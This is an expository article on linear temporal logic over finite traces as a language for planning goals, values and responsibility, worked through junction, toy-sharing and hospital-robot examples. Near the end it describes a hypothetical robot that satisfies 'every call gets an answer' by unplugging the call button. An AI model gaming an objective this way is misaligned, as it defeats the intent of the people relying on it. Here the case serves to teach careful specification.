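# Linear temporal logic as a language for goals, values and responsibility over plan executions

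## Plans, their executions, and goals about the whole course of events

Linear temporal logic (LTL) is a formal language for describing how events unfold over time. A formula of ordinary propositional logic, such as "the parcel is on the van", is true or false of one situation. LTL adds operators for "next", "always", "eventually" and "until", and its formulas are true or false of a whole sequence of situations. It can express "no collision ever happens" and "the parcel eventually arrives". The logic is called linear because each formula concerns a single sequence, with no branching into alternative futures.

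Automated planning is the branch of artificial intelligence in which programs search for a course of action that reaches a goal. Researchers in this field often use LTLf, a version of linear temporal logic for finite sequences. In *Anticipating Responsibility in Multiagent Planning*, Parker, Grandi and Lorini (2023) also use LTLf formulas to specify the outcomes for which an agent can be responsible. De Giacomo, Lorini, Parker and colleagues continue this work in *Responsibility Anticipation and Attribution in LTLf* (2025). A formula only specifies the outcome. To judge who is responsible for it, we have to compare what the agents did with what they could have done instead, and that requires a precise account of what a plan is and what happens when several agents carry out their plans at once.

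### Goals about the route

The simplest kind of planning goal is a condition on the final state, regardless of how the plan reaches it. For example, the goal may be that the boxes are in a stack and the robot is at the dock.

Many ordinary requirements can't be expressed as goals about the final state. "Never collide" applies at every moment of a journey, but a driver who hits another car, has the wreck towed away and still arrives on time has met the final-state goal. "Give way first" is about order. Both cars end up across the junction whichever goes ahead, so the final state is the same for a considerate driver and a pushy one. A promise binds someone from the moment they make it until the other person releases them. Someone who broke the promise on Tuesday and was released on Wednesday is in the same position on Thursday as someone who kept it throughout.

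Planning uses a simpler rule similar to the promise. *Rules on desirable State Sequences*, an outline of the planner TLPlan, gives this rule for stacking blocks: once block B is on block A, keep it there until block C is on B.

Goals about the whole course of events can also be written as conditions on the final state, if the state records the relevant history. For example, a designer can add a proposition that becomes true when a collision happens and is never deleted. "Never collide" then means that this proposition is false in the last state. Some planning tools do something similar internally. However, whoever describes the domain has to foresee every such goal and add rules to track it. With a temporal language, the goal is a separate formula, so a designer can change it without changing the domain description.

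### From tense logic to finite plans

The philosopher Arthur Prior introduced tense logic in the 1950s, with operators for "it was the case that" and "it will be the case that". He was interested in free will and predestination. Hans Kamp added "since" and "until" in his 1968 doctoral thesis. In 1977 the computer scientist Amir Pnueli proposed linear temporal logic as a way to verify programs, especially concurrent ones, in which several processes run side by side. A typical requirement is that every request eventually gets an answer. Such a program may have no final state because it is meant to run indefinitely, so Pnueli's logic deals with infinite sequences of states.

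Fahiem Bacchus and Froduald Kabanza brought temporal goals into planning in the 1990s. In their view, a goal specifies the desirable sequences of states, and a plan is correct if carrying it out yields one of them. Such goals can concern the final state, but they can also include deadlines and conditions that an agent has to maintain throughout.

Standard LTL is interpreted over infinite sequences, but plans end. De Giacomo and Vardi (2013), in *Linear Temporal Logic and Linear Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces*, observed that AI researchers often used LTL for finite sequences with little discussion of how this changes the meaning of formulas. They credited earlier papers for the finite version and studied it as a logic in its own right. They worked out how much it can express and showed that some familiar formulas mean something quite different when there is a last moment. According to their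 later paper, *Synthesis for LTL and LDL on Finite Traces* (2015), the finite version is the basis for the trajectory constraints in version 3.0 of PDDL, a common input language for planners.

### States, actions and traces

The model of Parker and colleagues starts from a finite set of agents, a set of propositions (statements that can be true at one moment and false at another) and a finite set of actions. A *state* is the set of propositions that are true at a given moment, and all others are false. With three propositions, there are eight possible states.

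All agents act at once, each performing one action per time step. The *action theory* fixes the next state from the current state and everyone's actions. It contains two conditions for every agent i, action a and proposition p:

- The positive effect condition γ⁺(i, a, p). If it holds when i performs a, then p becomes true in the next state, provided no other action interferes.
- The negative effect condition γ⁻(i, a, p), which works the same way for making p false.

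Both conditions can refer to the current state and to what another agent j is doing at that moment, using expressions of the form do(j, b).

Interference needs a rule. Suppose one operator raises a barrier while another lowers it. The model resolves the conflict by inertia, so the barrier stays where it was. Parker and colleagues spell this out in the longer version of their paper, and the rule comes to the following. Let P be the set of propositions that at least one of the current actions would make true, and N the set that at least one would make false. Then

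next state = (current state \ (N \ P)) ∪ (P \ N)

where "\" means "without". A proposition in P alone becomes true, and one in N alone becomes false. A proposition in both sets or in neither keeps the value it had. Numbers do not count here: three operators raising the barrier against one lowering it still leave it where it was.

Every agent also has an action called Skip, which changes nothing because its effect conditions are all false. The model treats an unavailable action the same way. An agent can still choose it, but doing so has no effect.

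An *individual plan* of length k is a fixed sequence of k actions for one agent, and a *joint plan* consists of one such sequence for every agent. "Fixed" is meant literally. An agent with the plan "Skip, then Move" moves at the second step whatever happened at the first. (A rule that adjusts each action to what has happened so far is a strategy, which is a richer object.)

A joint plan generates exactly one *trace* from a given initial state. The trace is the finite record of the resulting states and actions, which Parker and colleagues call a history. For example, the trace of a joint plan of length two has three states, at time points 0, 1 and 2, and two rounds of actions, at time points 0 and 1. LTLf formulas are true or false of these traces. Because traces include actions, a formula can describe both what an agent did and what resulted.

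Many models of responsibility use a state transition function instead of effect conditions. The function lists the next state for every combination of state and actions. For two agents with two actions each and three propositions, it has 8 × 4 = 32 entries. For ten such agents and eleven propositions, it has more than two million. An action theory for the larger case has 440 effect conditions, and the half that belong to Skip are all "false". Parker and colleagues prove that action theories can describe everything that state transition functions can, with at most polynomial growth in size. They conjecture that the theories will stay small in most applications.

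The do(j, b) expressions are also provably indispensable. Consider an example with two agents, each with two actions, and a proposition that becomes true exactly when both choose the same action. Each action's effect depends on what the other agent does, so the conditions have to mention the other agent's action. Collisions are somewhat similar, since they too can depend on what both agents do.

### Two vehicles at a junction

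The running example of Parker and colleagues has an autonomous vehicle, vehicle 1, approaching a junction with vehicle 2 somewhere nearby. Each vehicle can Move or Skip. There are three propositions: *crossed1*, *crossed2* and *collision*. Only three effect conditions are ever true:

- γ⁺(1, Move, crossed1) = ¬(¬crossed2 ∧ do(2, Move)) ∧ ¬collision
- γ⁺(2, Move, crossed2) = ¬(¬crossed1 ∧ do(1, Move)) ∧ ¬collision
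- γ⁺(1, Move, collision) = ¬crossed1 ∧ ¬crossed2 ∧ do(2, Move)

A vehicle that moves gets across unless the other vehicle has yet to cross and moves at the same moment, or a crash has already blocked the way. If both move while neither has crossed, they collide. The collision is listed only under vehicle 1's action because the condition already requires vehicle 2 to be moving, so a second entry would add nothing. This does not mean that vehicle 1 is to blame.

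Actions in this small domain have no negative effects, so a vehicle that has crossed stays across and a collision stays recorded. The states therefore happen to include the record-keeping described earlier, and an early crash is still visible in the last state.

Vehicle 1 knows the full action theory, but it does not know what vehicle 2 plans to do or whether vehicle 2 has already crossed. The model represents the uncertainty about whether vehicle 2 has crossed by a set of possible initial states, here the empty state (nobody has crossed, no collision) and the state {crossed2}. The example does not specify what vehicle 2 knows.

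Each vehicle has four individual plans of length two, so there are 16 joint plans. The table, worked out here from the three conditions above, shows what happens under each joint plan when neither vehicle has crossed at the start.

| Vehicle 1 ↓ / Vehicle 2 → | Move, Move | Move, Skip | Skip, Move | Skip, Skip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Move, Move** | collision at step 1 | collision at step 1 | 1 crosses, then 2 | only 1 crosses, at step 1 |
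| **Move, Skip** | collision at step 1 | collision at step 1 | 1 crosses, then 2 | only 1 crosses, at step 1 |
| **Skip, Move** | 2 crosses, then 1 | 2 crosses, then 1 | collision at step 2 | only 1 crosses, at step 2 |
| **Skip, Skip** | only 2 crosses, at step 1 | only 2 crosses, at step 1 | only 2 crosses, at step 2 | nobody crosses |

The entry for "Skip, Move" (vehicle 1) and "Move, Skip" (vehicle 2) comes from a trace that starts in the empty state. At the first step, vehicle 2 moves alone, its condition for *crossed2* holds, and the next state is {crossed2}. At the second step, vehicle 1 moves. Vehicle 2 is already across, so the last state is {crossed1, crossed2}. If vehicle 2 also waits for one step, the first step changes nothing and both vehicles move at the second and collide, so waiting one step helps only if the other vehicle does not wait too.

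Five of the 16 joint plans end in a collision, and vehicle 1 gets across in seven. The model contains no information about how likely vehicle 2 is to choose each plan, so these counts are not probabilities.

Four joint plans get both vehicles across, and all four end in the same state, {crossed1, crossed2}. Vehicle 1 goes first in two of them and vehicle 2 goes first in the other two. If vehicle 1 is required to give way, only the plans where vehicle 2 goes first satisfy the requirement, and no condition on the final state can distinguish them from the plans that violate it. The plans in the first two rows differ only in their actions. Their sequences of states are the same because a second Move by vehicle 1 changes nothing.

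Only the last row has no collisions, but vehicle 1 never crosses in that row. No row gets it across every time. If vehicle 2 has already crossed at the start, however, no joint plan leads to a collision, and vehicle 1 crosses in 12 of the 16 joint plans, which are all the ones where it moves. Vehicle 1 has to pick a row without knowing the column or which of the two starting positions it is in.

### Having a duty and answering for what happened

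"Responsible" has two senses. A driver approaching a junction is responsible for not hitting anyone, meaning that she has a duty, which is usually called forward-looking responsibility. After a crash, people ask whether she was responsible in the backward-looking sense, meaning whether she has to answer for what happened. Parker and colleagues deal only with backward-looking responsibility, which is often used to decide sanctions or rewards in systems of several agents.

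Having a duty and being answerable for an outcome don't always go together. A vehicle that skips twice has a duty not to collide throughout, but has no collision to answer for. It is also the reason it failed to cross, and one can hold it answerable for that even if it never had a duty to cross.

A designer can write the content of a duty in LTLf as a formula φ, a value that the agents are meant to satisfy. Backward-looking responsibility then concerns a trace on which ¬φ came true. The logic does not help in choosing φ. Before writing the formula, people have to decide whether collisions are bad, or whether vehicle 1 should be the one to give way.

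Before anyone moves, an agent can also check what it might later be responsible for in the backward-looking sense. Parker and colleagues call this anticipation, and it is not a duty. For vehicle 1 and the plan "Move, Skip", the second row of the table contains two collisions, both of which vehicle 1 would have avoided by waiting for one step.

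## The operators of LTLf and how a formula is checked on a trace

An LTLf formula describes a trace by combining statements about single moments. Parker and colleagues use two kinds of basic statement, which logicians call atoms. State atoms are propositions, such as *crossed1*, and action atoms are the do(i, a) expressions familiar from the effect conditions. The grammar is

φ ::= p | do(i, a) | ¬φ | φ ∧ φ | Xφ | φ U φ

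where each option between the bars is one way of making a formula. X stands for "next" and U for "until". "Or" (∨) and "implies" (→) are the usual abbreviations, and ⊤ is a formula that is always true. Formulas can nest, so X(¬crossed1 ∧ X crossed1) means that vehicle 1 is not across at time 1 but is across at time 2.

### When a formula is true

Take a trace with states at time points 0 to k and actions at time points 0 to k−1. Negation and conjunction work as usual, and the other clauses are:

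- p is true at t if the state at t contains p.
- do(i, a) is true at t if t < k and agent i performs a at t.
- Xφ is true at t if t < k and φ is true at t+1.
- φ U ψ is true at t if there is a time point t′, with t ≤ t′ ≤ k, such that ψ is true at t′ and φ is true at every time point from t up to but not including t′.

This "until" includes the present, so if ψ is true at t, then φ U ψ is true at t regardless of φ. Some authors prefer a strict version that depends only on later time points. *First-order Temporal Logic on Finite Traces* (Artale, Mazzullo and Ozaki, 2022) starts from the strict "until" and defines "next" in terms of it.

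A formula is true of the whole trace if it is true at time 0. If vehicle 2 crosses at the first step, crossed2 is false of the trace because vehicle 2 was not across at time 0, but X crossed2 is true. *Little Tricky Logic* (2022), a survey of misconceptions about LTL, includes questions that pair a formula with a trace, and some of the wrong answers suggest that people may have thought they could skip the beginning of the trace.

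### Eventually, always and the weak operators

"Eventually" (F) and "always" (G) are abbreviations:

Fφ = ⊤ U φ

Gφ = ¬(⊤ U ¬φ)

Since ⊤ is true everywhere, ⊤ U φ only requires φ to be true at some point between now and the end. Gφ requires φ to be true at every point from now to the end.

Parker and colleagues print the second definition as ¬(⊤ U φ), with a negation missing. So do Grandi, Lorini and Parker, in *Moral Planning Agents with LTL Values*. Taken literally, G¬collision would then mean that there is never a moment without a collision. Both papers define Fφ as ¬G¬φ, so the slip affects F too, and F crossed1 would mean that at some point vehicle 1 is *not* across. Their examples use both operators in the ordinary sense, and De Giacomo and Vardi give the correct definitions. (De Giacomo and Vardi have a slip of their own: their informal explanation of "until" swaps its two arguments,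 although their formal clause is right.)

No action happens at time k, so every do(i, a) is false there. G do(1, Skip) is therefore false on every trace, even when vehicle 1 skips at every step. To express "vehicle 1 always skips", we can write G¬do(1, Move) instead. Grandi and colleagues use this negative form in their example of a robot sharing out toys between two children, where one value forbids anyone to take a toy from someone else.

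Xφ is false at the last time point whatever φ is, because there is no next time point. Often we want something more lenient. *Weak next*, written Nφ here, is true if φ is true at the next time point or if there isn't one. It is definable as ¬X¬φ. *Weak until* similarly drops the requirement that ψ ever becomes true:

φ W ψ = (φ U ψ) ∨ Gφ

With both kinds of "next", each temporal operator splits into a part about the present and a part about the next time point:

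- Fφ is equivalent to φ ∨ XFφ.
- Gφ is equivalent to φ ∧ NGφ.
- φ U ψ is equivalent to ψ ∨ (φ ∧ X(φ U ψ)).
- φ W ψ is equivalent to ψ ∨ (φ ∧ N(φ W ψ)).

F and U use the strict "next", so they are false if what they require has not happened by the last time point. G and W use the weak "next", so they are true if they have not been violated by then.

### Working backwards through a trace

These equivalences let us check a formula by working backward from the last time point, where there is no future to consider. At each earlier time point, the answer depends only on the current state and actions and on the answers already found for the next time point.

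The table shows how formulas are checked on the earlier junction trace, in which vehicle 1 follows the plan "Skip, Move" and vehicle 2 follows "Move, Skip", so vehicle 2 crosses first. It has a row for each formula and each smaller formula inside it, and is filled in from right to left.

| Formula | Time 0 | Time 1 | Time 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| collision | false | false | false |
| ¬collision | true | true | true |
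| **G¬collision** | true | true | true |
| crossed1 | false | false | true |
| **F crossed1** | true | true | true |
| ¬crossed1 | true | true | false |
| crossed2 | false | true | true |
| **(¬crossed1) U crossed2** | true | true | true |

G¬collision is true at time 2 because there is no collision in that state. It is also true at times 1 and 0, because in each case there is no collision and G¬collision is true at the next time point.

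F crossed1 is true at time 2 because vehicle 1 is across. Vehicle 1 is not yet across at time 1, but F crossed1 is true then because it is true at time 2. It is true at time 0 because it is true at time 1.

The "until" formula is true at times 2 and 1 because vehicle 2 is already across. At time 0 vehicle 2 is not across, so the formula is true only if vehicle 1 is not across either and the formula is true at time 1. Both conditions hold, so the formula is true at time 0.

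Now suppose vehicle 1 goes first, so that vehicle 1 does "Move, Skip" and vehicle 2 does "Skip, Move". The final state is the same as before, so the "until" formula is true at time 2. At time 1, vehicle 1 is across and vehicle 2 is not, so the formula is false, which makes it false at time 0 too. The formula's truth at time 0 therefore depends on the order of crossing.

### "Until" is also a demand on vehicle 2

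The formula (¬crossed1) U crossed2 is too strong as a definition of giving way, because it requires vehicle 2 to cross at some point in the trace. If both vehicles skip twice, vehicle 1 has given way throughout, but the formula is false since crossed2 never becomes true. Under this definition, vehicle 1 would violate its duty to give way whenever vehicle 2 chose not to cross.

Weak until (W) does not require its second argument to become true. The formula (¬crossed1) W crossed2 is true when both vehicles skip throughout, and still false when vehicle 1 crosses first.

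Weak until also accepts collisions. Of the 16 joint plans that start with neither vehicle across, five satisfy the "until" formula and eleven satisfy the weak version. The extra six are the plan in which nobody moves and all five plans with a collision. After a crash neither vehicle can get across, so ¬crossed1 stays true to the end and, under the weak formula, a vehicle that drove into the other one counts as having given way. A designer who uses weak until here therefore needs to add G¬collision, which leaves six joint plans. In the other possible starting position, where vehicle 2 is already across at time 0, both versions are true immediately and place no restriction on vehicle 1.

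### Why checking one trace is cheap

Parker and colleagues prove that checking whether a joint plan satisfies a formula takes polynomial time, meaning that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input size. The program first uses the action theory to generate the trace one step at a time, then evaluates the formula on it.

For the second stage they argue by induction on the length of the formula: if the smaller formulas are quick to check, so is the larger one. This leaves out a detail that matters when writing a program. A program that rechecks the inner formula from scratch each time can take exponentially long when many "untils" are nested. Storing the answers in a table avoids this. The table above has 8 rows and 3 columns, so 24 cells. In general there is one row for each part of the formula and one column for each time point, and each cell can be filled in by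 looking at a few others. A formula with 20 parts and a plan of 100 steps, which has 101 time points, need 2,020 cells.

This section covers checking a formula on a single given trace. Finding a plan that makes the formula true is much harder, as is comparing what happened with everything the agents could have done instead.

### What changes when there is a last moment

LTL and LTLf have the same temporal operators, but the presence of a last time point is enough to break several familiar equivalences.

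On an infinite trace, ¬Xφ and X¬φ are interchangeable, because there is always a next time point and φ is either true or false there. At the last time point of a finite trace, Xφ and X¬φ are both false, so ¬Xφ is true while X¬φ is false. The formula ¬X⊤, which many authors abbreviate as *last*, is true only at the last time point of a trace, so it is never true on an infinite trace.

This can make an ordinary-looking rule fail even when nobody did anything wrong. Suppose a designer writes "if vehicle 2 is not across now, vehicle 1 is not across at the next moment" as G(¬crossed2 → X¬crossed1). If both vehicles skip throughout, the rule fails at time 2, the last time point, because vehicle 2 is not across and X¬crossed1 is false when there is no next time point. Replacing X with weak next fixes this. Rules that begin with an action, such as G(do(1, Move) → X¬collision), don't have this problem,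 since no action happens at the last time point.

A more surprising change concerns combinations of F and G. On an infinite trace, GFφ means that φ is true infinitely often, and FGφ means that from some point on φ is true forever. A traffic light that alternates for ever between red and green satisfies GF green but not FG green. On a finite trace, both formulas mean that φ is true at the last time point:

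- If GFφ is true, then Fφ is true at the last time point. There is nothing after it, so φ has to be true there. Conversely, if φ is true at the end, it lies ahead of (or at) every time point.
- If FGφ is true, then φ is true from some point to the end, which includes the end. Conversely, if φ is true at the last time point, Gφ is true there.

De Giacomo and Vardi conclude that applying "always" directly to "eventually", or the other way round, adds nothing useful in LTLf, since both combinations only require the formula to hold in the final state. Nesting the two operators can still be useful when an implication separates them. For example, G(request → F answer) means that an answer comes with or after every request. Grandi and colleagues use the direct combination to write goals about the final state. In their toy-sharing example, FG EqShare requires both children to have the same number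 of toys at the end of the plan, however the toys were distributed earlier.

Artale and colleagues give the related example that FG(φ ∨ ψ) and FGφ ∨ FGψ are equivalent on finite traces but not on infinite ones. On an infinite trace, the traffic light is always red or green, so FG(red ∨ green) is true, but it never stays on one colour, so FG red and FG green are both false. A finite trace ends on one colour, so either FG red or FG green is true.

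Ordinary LTL can still handle finite traces. De Giacomo and Vardi add a proposition, *Tail*, that is true during the plan and false forever afterwards. They then translate each "next" and "until" so that what it requires must happen while *Tail* is true. A program for infinite traces can then be used to answer questions about finite ones.

### Safety and liveness

People who verify programs often distinguish two kinds of property of infinite traces. A *safety* property rules out something bad, such as a collision. If a trace violates it, the violation occurs within some finite prefix, and nothing later can repair it. A *liveness* property requires something good to happen, such as vehicle 1 getting across. Formally, every finite trace has some infinite continuation that satisfies the property (Tripakis 2019, *Safety and Liveness*), so it is never too late to satisfy the formula. According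 to the RWTH Aachen lecture slides *Safety and Liveness Properties*, violating a safety property takes finite time, while violating a liveness property takes infinite time.

The weak-until version of "give way" is a safety property, since it is violated only if vehicle 1 crosses before vehicle 2, which happens at a definite moment. The version with ordinary until is the conjunction of the weak-until version and the liveness property F crossed2. The liveness part made vehicle 1 depend on vehicle 2's decision.

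De Giacomo and Vardi point out that "liveness" is something of a misnomer for finite traces. If vehicle 1 has not crossed by the end of the plan, F crossed1 is false, and no later step can make it true. Every formula has a definite truth value once execution has finished, which is convenient for judging responsibility.

Tripakis's condition also ranges over all logically possible continuations, including ones that the domain forbids. After a crash at the junction, for instance, F crossed1 can no longer be satisfied in the domain, although many logically possible continuations satisfy it.

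### The horizon can flip the verdict

Someone has to decide how long the trace is before a formula can be given a definite verdict, and that decision can affect whether the formula is true.

If vehicle 2 crosses at the first step and vehicle 1 at the second, the truth of F crossed1 depends on the horizon. With a horizon of one step, the formula is false because vehicle 1 has not crossed, and vehicle 1 might have to answer for the violation. With a horizon of two, the formula is true and there is no violation, even though vehicle 1 did the same thing at the first step in both cases.

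An "always" formula can change from true to false as the trace gets longer. If both vehicles follow "Skip, Move", then G¬collision is true after one step and false after two. Formulas about the end of the plan can change truth value repeatedly. On the trace in which vehicle 2 crosses first, FG(crossed2 ∧ ¬crossed1) is false if the trace stops at time 0, true if it stops at time 1 and false again if it stops at time 2.

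Artale and colleagues work out which verdicts on a finite trace carry over to its infinite continuations. For a condition φ on a single state, a true Fφ and a false Gφ are final, because every continuation has the same verdict. A false Fφ and a true Gφ are provisional, because a later state can change them, although at least one continuation preserves each verdict.

The *frozen extension* of a finite trace repeats its last state forever. If a formula contains neither X nor action atoms, its LTLf verdict on the finite trace is always the same as its ordinary LTL verdict on the frozen extension. One can check this clause by clause, since every state after the last time point is identical and looking further ahead adds no information. Judging such a formula at the end of a plan therefore amounts to assuming that the world stops changing there. If vehicle 2 has yet to move when the plan ends,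 the verdict is the one that would be right if vehicle 2 never moved.

This assumption is sometimes harmless. Once the parcel is delivered, or the wreck is in the junction, more time doesn't change whether it happened. The assumption is much less reasonable when an agent has only postponed something. When Grandi and colleagues compare plans of different lengths, they pad the shorter plan with *skip* so that both run for the same time. This addresses part of the problem by making the comparison fairer, but somebody still has to choose the common length.

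### LTLf+ and behaviour that never ends

For systems that run indefinitely, any horizon is artificial. A shuttle that has to keep returning to its depot does not fulfil its task by being there at time 100. Aminof, De Giacomo and colleagues (2024), in *LTLf+ and PPLTL+*, extend LTLf to infinite traces by asking which finite beginnings, or prefixes, of the trace satisfy an LTLf formula Φ. There are four options:

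| Form | What it requires of an infinite trace | Class of property |
|---|---|---|
| ∀Φ | every non-empty prefix satisfies Φ | safety |
| ∃Φ | at least one prefix satisfies Φ | guarantee |
| ∀∃Φ | infinitely many prefixes satisfy Φ | recurrence |
| ∃∀Φ | all but finitely many prefixes satisfy Φ | persistence |

"And", "or" and "not" can combine formulas of these classes, and the resulting logic can express exactly the same properties of infinite traces as LTL. The classes come from a hierarchy that Manna and Pnueli described in 1990.

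At the junction, ∀(G¬collision) means that there is never a collision, and ∃(F crossed1) means that vehicle 1 eventually crosses. The weak version of giving way is ∀((¬crossed1) W crossed2).

The quantifiers also restore the distinction lost on finite traces. On a prefix, FG depot means only that the shuttle is at the depot when the prefix ends. So ∀∃(FG depot) means that it is there infinitely often, and ∃∀(FG depot) means that it eventually arrives and stays forever. The formula ∀∃(F depot) would not require the shuttle to be there infinitely often, because after a single visit F depot holds on every longer prefix.

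The position of the quantifier also matters in combined goals. Aminof and colleagues write "reach the goal while maintaining a safety condition" as ∃(F goal ∧ G safe). This requires safety only up to the end of some prefix that contains the goal. A vehicle could cross safely, crash a minute later and still satisfy the formula. If the safety condition must hold throughout the execution, the formula has to be ∃(F goal) ∧ ∀(G safe).

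LTLf+ is attractive in practice for synthesis, the automatic construction of a strategy that guarantees a formula whatever the environment does. Programs can process each finite formula with the automata already used for LTLf, which avoids a notoriously difficult step in LTL synthesis. In the worst case, synthesis for LTLf+ is no harder than for LTLf. However, deciding whether any trace satisfies an LTLf+ formula takes exponential space in the worst case, compared with polynomial space for LTL. Aminof and colleagues also present PPLTL+, a related logic whose finite formulas describe the past with "yesterday" and "since", and which does not need this extra space.

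*Solving MDPs with LTLf+ and PPLTL+ Temporal Objectives* (2025) applies both logics to Markov decision processes, in which actions have random effects. *Infinite Trace Objectives with Finite Trace Techniques* (2026) translates arbitrary LTL formulas into LTLf+, so that finite-trace methods can be applied to existing specifications. *Symbolic Synthesis for LTLf+ Obligations* (2026) focuses on formulas that use only ∀ and ∃. For example, ∀Φ_d → (∃Φ_1 ∧ … ∧ ∃Φ_n) means that if the trace always respects the domain Φ_d, it eventually achieves each of the goals Φ_1 to Φ_n. "Obligation" is a technical name for this class of properties and doesn't refer to duties.

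LTLf+ removes the need to put a horizon into the formula, but people still judge responsibility at a particular time. If the shuttle must return to its depot infinitely often, no one can ever show from its record so far that it has broken this requirement, however long it has been away. To hold it to account, they must either set a deadline, which brings back a finite horizon, or show from the rule it uses to choose actions that it will never return.

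## Turning a goal or value into a formula

Most goals and values start out as an English sentence that somebody has to translate into LTLf. The same few kinds of sentence recur. In 1999 the software engineers Matthew Dwyer, George Avrunin and James Corbett published a catalogue of *specification patterns*, which are ready-made temporal formulas for common requirements in program verification. A user picks a pattern and fills in the propositions.

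### Six common forms

The table gives one formula for each of six forms useful in planning, with the catalogue's name for the pattern where there is one.

| Form | Formula | Example at the junction | Pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Achieve something | Fφ | F crossed1 | existence |
| Maintain a condition | Gφ | G¬collision | universality |
| Forbid an act | G¬do(i, a) | G¬do(1, Move) | absence |
| Order two events | (¬φ) W ψ | (¬crossed1) W crossed2 | precedence |
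| Respond to a trigger | G(φ → Fψ) | G(do(2, Move) → F crossed2) | response |
| Hold at the end | FGφ | FG(crossed1 ∧ crossed2) | – |

In the junction example, the response formula means that whenever vehicle 2 tries to cross, it gets across then or later. The last form is used in planning.

Each pattern in the catalogue also comes with a choice of scope, the stretch of the trace where it applies. For example, the scope in "vehicle 1 never moves after a collision" is the time after a collision, so the formula is G(collision → G¬do(1, Move)).

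### The toy-sharing values

Grandi and colleagues write out a complete set of values for their childcare robot, Rob, who looks after two children, Adam and Beth, and up to four toys. A state consists of propositions of the form Has(i, A), meaning that agent i has toy A. The actions are *skip* and 24 actions of the form Move(i, j, A), an attempt to move toy A from agent i to agent j. Any of the three agents can attempt any move. The attempt succeeds if i has the toy and nobody else is trying to take it from i at that moment.

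The robot and the children share three values:

- **Subsistence.** Each child has at least one toy at the end. This takes two formulas, FG AtLeast(toys, Adam, 1) and FG AtLeast(toys, Beth, 1).
- **Property.** Nobody takes a toy from someone else, although agents may give away their own. The formula is G applied to the conjunction of ¬do(i, Move(j, l, A)) for every toy A and all agents with i ≠ j and j ≠ l.
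- **Equality.** Both children have the same number of toys at the end: FG EqShare(toys, {Adam, Beth}).

AtLeast and EqShare are abbreviations for long propositional formulas. AtLeast(toys, Adam, 1) is Has(Adam, 1) ∨ Has(Adam, 2) ∨ Has(Adam, 3) ∨ Has(Adam, 4), and "at least two" is a disjunction over the six pairs of toys. EqShare means that for some number n, each child has at least n toys and does not have at least n + 1. The number n can be zero, so EqShare is true if Rob keeps everything. Property expands into 48 prohibitions, because three agents can each attempt 24 moves, and in 24 of the 72 combinations the agent is giving away its own toy.

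The choice of temporal operator matters as much as the condition inside it. Suppose Rob starts with two toys, gives one to Adam at the first step and gives the other to Beth at the second. The shares are equal at time 0, when neither child has anything, unequal at time 1 and equal again at time 2, so FG EqShare is true and G EqShare is false. From this start, no plan can satisfy G EqShare together with subsistence and property, because Rob can hand over only one toy per step and the children can't take toys themselves without violating property.

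Replacing FG with F in the subsistence formulas makes them weaker. If there is only one toy, Rob can give it to Adam, who then passes it to Beth. Both F AtLeast(toys, Adam, 1) and F AtLeast(toys, Beth, 1) are then true, although Adam ends up with nothing. This could be a loophole or ordinary turn-taking, depending on what the person writing the values intended.

### Outcomes, acts and the choice of atoms

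Subsistence and equality are about states of affairs, so their formulas use only state atoms, while the formula for property uses action atoms because property is about what agents do. Grandi and colleagues call subsistence and equality consequentialist values, after the ethical theories that judge conduct by its results. They call property deontological, after the theories that judge conduct by the kind of act it is.

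At the junction, the two approaches can give the same verdicts. The earlier version of giving way required two formulas about outcomes, (¬crossed1) W crossed2 and G¬collision. If neither vehicle has crossed at the start, the same six of the 16 joint plans satisfy the single prohibition (¬do(1, Move)) W crossed2. The two approaches agree because, in this action theory, moving too early always changes the state, as vehicle 1 either crosses first or crashes. If engines could stall, vehicle 1 could try to push in and stall, which would violate the prohibition but neither of the outcome formulas. The designer's choice between them then determines whether a failed attempt counts as a violation.

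The property formula counts failed attempts too. If Beth tries to take a toy from Adam that he doesn't have, nothing moves, but the formula is still false. It also treats some cases in ways that many people would reject:

- *Has* records who is holding a toy and not who owns it. If Beth takes Adam's toy and he takes it back, both count as taking.
- There is no atom for consent, so Rob violates property if he carries a toy from Adam to Beth at Adam's request.
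- One formula covers everybody. Once anyone has taken a toy, it is false for good, and further thefts make no difference. Grandi and colleagues note that a different model, by Louise Dennis and colleagues, can track repeated violations.

A designer could fix the first two by adding atoms such as *Owns* and *Agreed*, with rules for how they change. They could fix the third by writing a separate formula for each agent, much as subsistence has one for each child.

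Avoiding harm can also be written as a formula. *Logic-Based Ethical Planning* (Grandi, Lorini and colleagues, 2022) describes a hospital robot that delivers blood and sometimes finds a person in its way. It can ask the person to move, which causes a delay, or sound a loud horn. Its values are G¬dangerous and G¬annoyed, and its goals are F destination and F(destination ∧ ¬delayed).

The LTLf in that paper has no action atoms and uses propositions to track what the robot did, so these values are about its actions, even though they look like values about outcomes. The action theory makes *annoyed* true whenever the robot sounds the horn, and *dangerous* true whenever it does so near the operating theatre. G¬dangerous therefore means "never sound the horn near the operating theatre", whether or not the noise harms anyone. Asking never makes *annoyed* true, however often the robot asks. Whoever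 wrote the action theory made these choices before writing any temporal formula.

Grandi and colleagues also say that their hospital model is less suited to values that can be met to different degrees. The formula G¬annoyed is false whether the horn disturbs one visitor or a whole ward. A designer could add a proposition for "more than ten people disturbed", but would have to justify that threshold.

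### Formulas that are too easy to satisfy

Even with suitable atoms, a formula can look right but not express what was intended. Suppose someone wants vehicle 1 to move only when vehicle 2 is already across, and writes F(do(1, Move) → crossed2). An implication is true whenever its first part is false. Since do(1, Move) is always false at the last time point, the implication is true there, which makes the formula true of every finite trace, including those with a collision. The intended formula is G(do(1, Move) → crossed2).

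F(p → q) is still too weak when p and q are state atoms. For example, F(crossed1 → crossed2) is true of any trace that starts with vehicle 1 not yet across. If the aim is for both vehicles to get across, the formula should be F(crossed1 ∧ crossed2). Conjunction usually belongs under F, and implication under G.

A subtler problem with the response form is that a plan can satisfy it by preventing the request. Suppose hospital staff can call the delivery robot with a button, and the rule is that every call gets an answer, written as G(call → F answer). A robot that answers every call satisfies the formula, but so does one that unplugs the button before anyone can use it. A planner that searches for any plan satisfying the formula treats both as equally good, and unplugging the button may well be the shorter plan.

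The formula has two other weaknesses. One answer is enough for ten earlier calls, because the same answer can satisfy "eventually" for each of them. And a call at the last time point needs an answer at that same time point, so the robot can violate the rule just because a call came too late.

Verification researchers have a partial remedy called a *vacuity check*. Ilan Beer and colleagues published an efficient version in 1997. A formula is vacuously true if some part of it makes no difference to the verdict. For an implication under "always" or "eventually", we can test this by replacing the second part with ⊥, a formula that is always false, and checking again:

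- G(call → F answer) becomes G(call → ⊥), which is equivalent to G¬call. If the trace satisfies this as well, there were no calls and the original formula was vacuously true.
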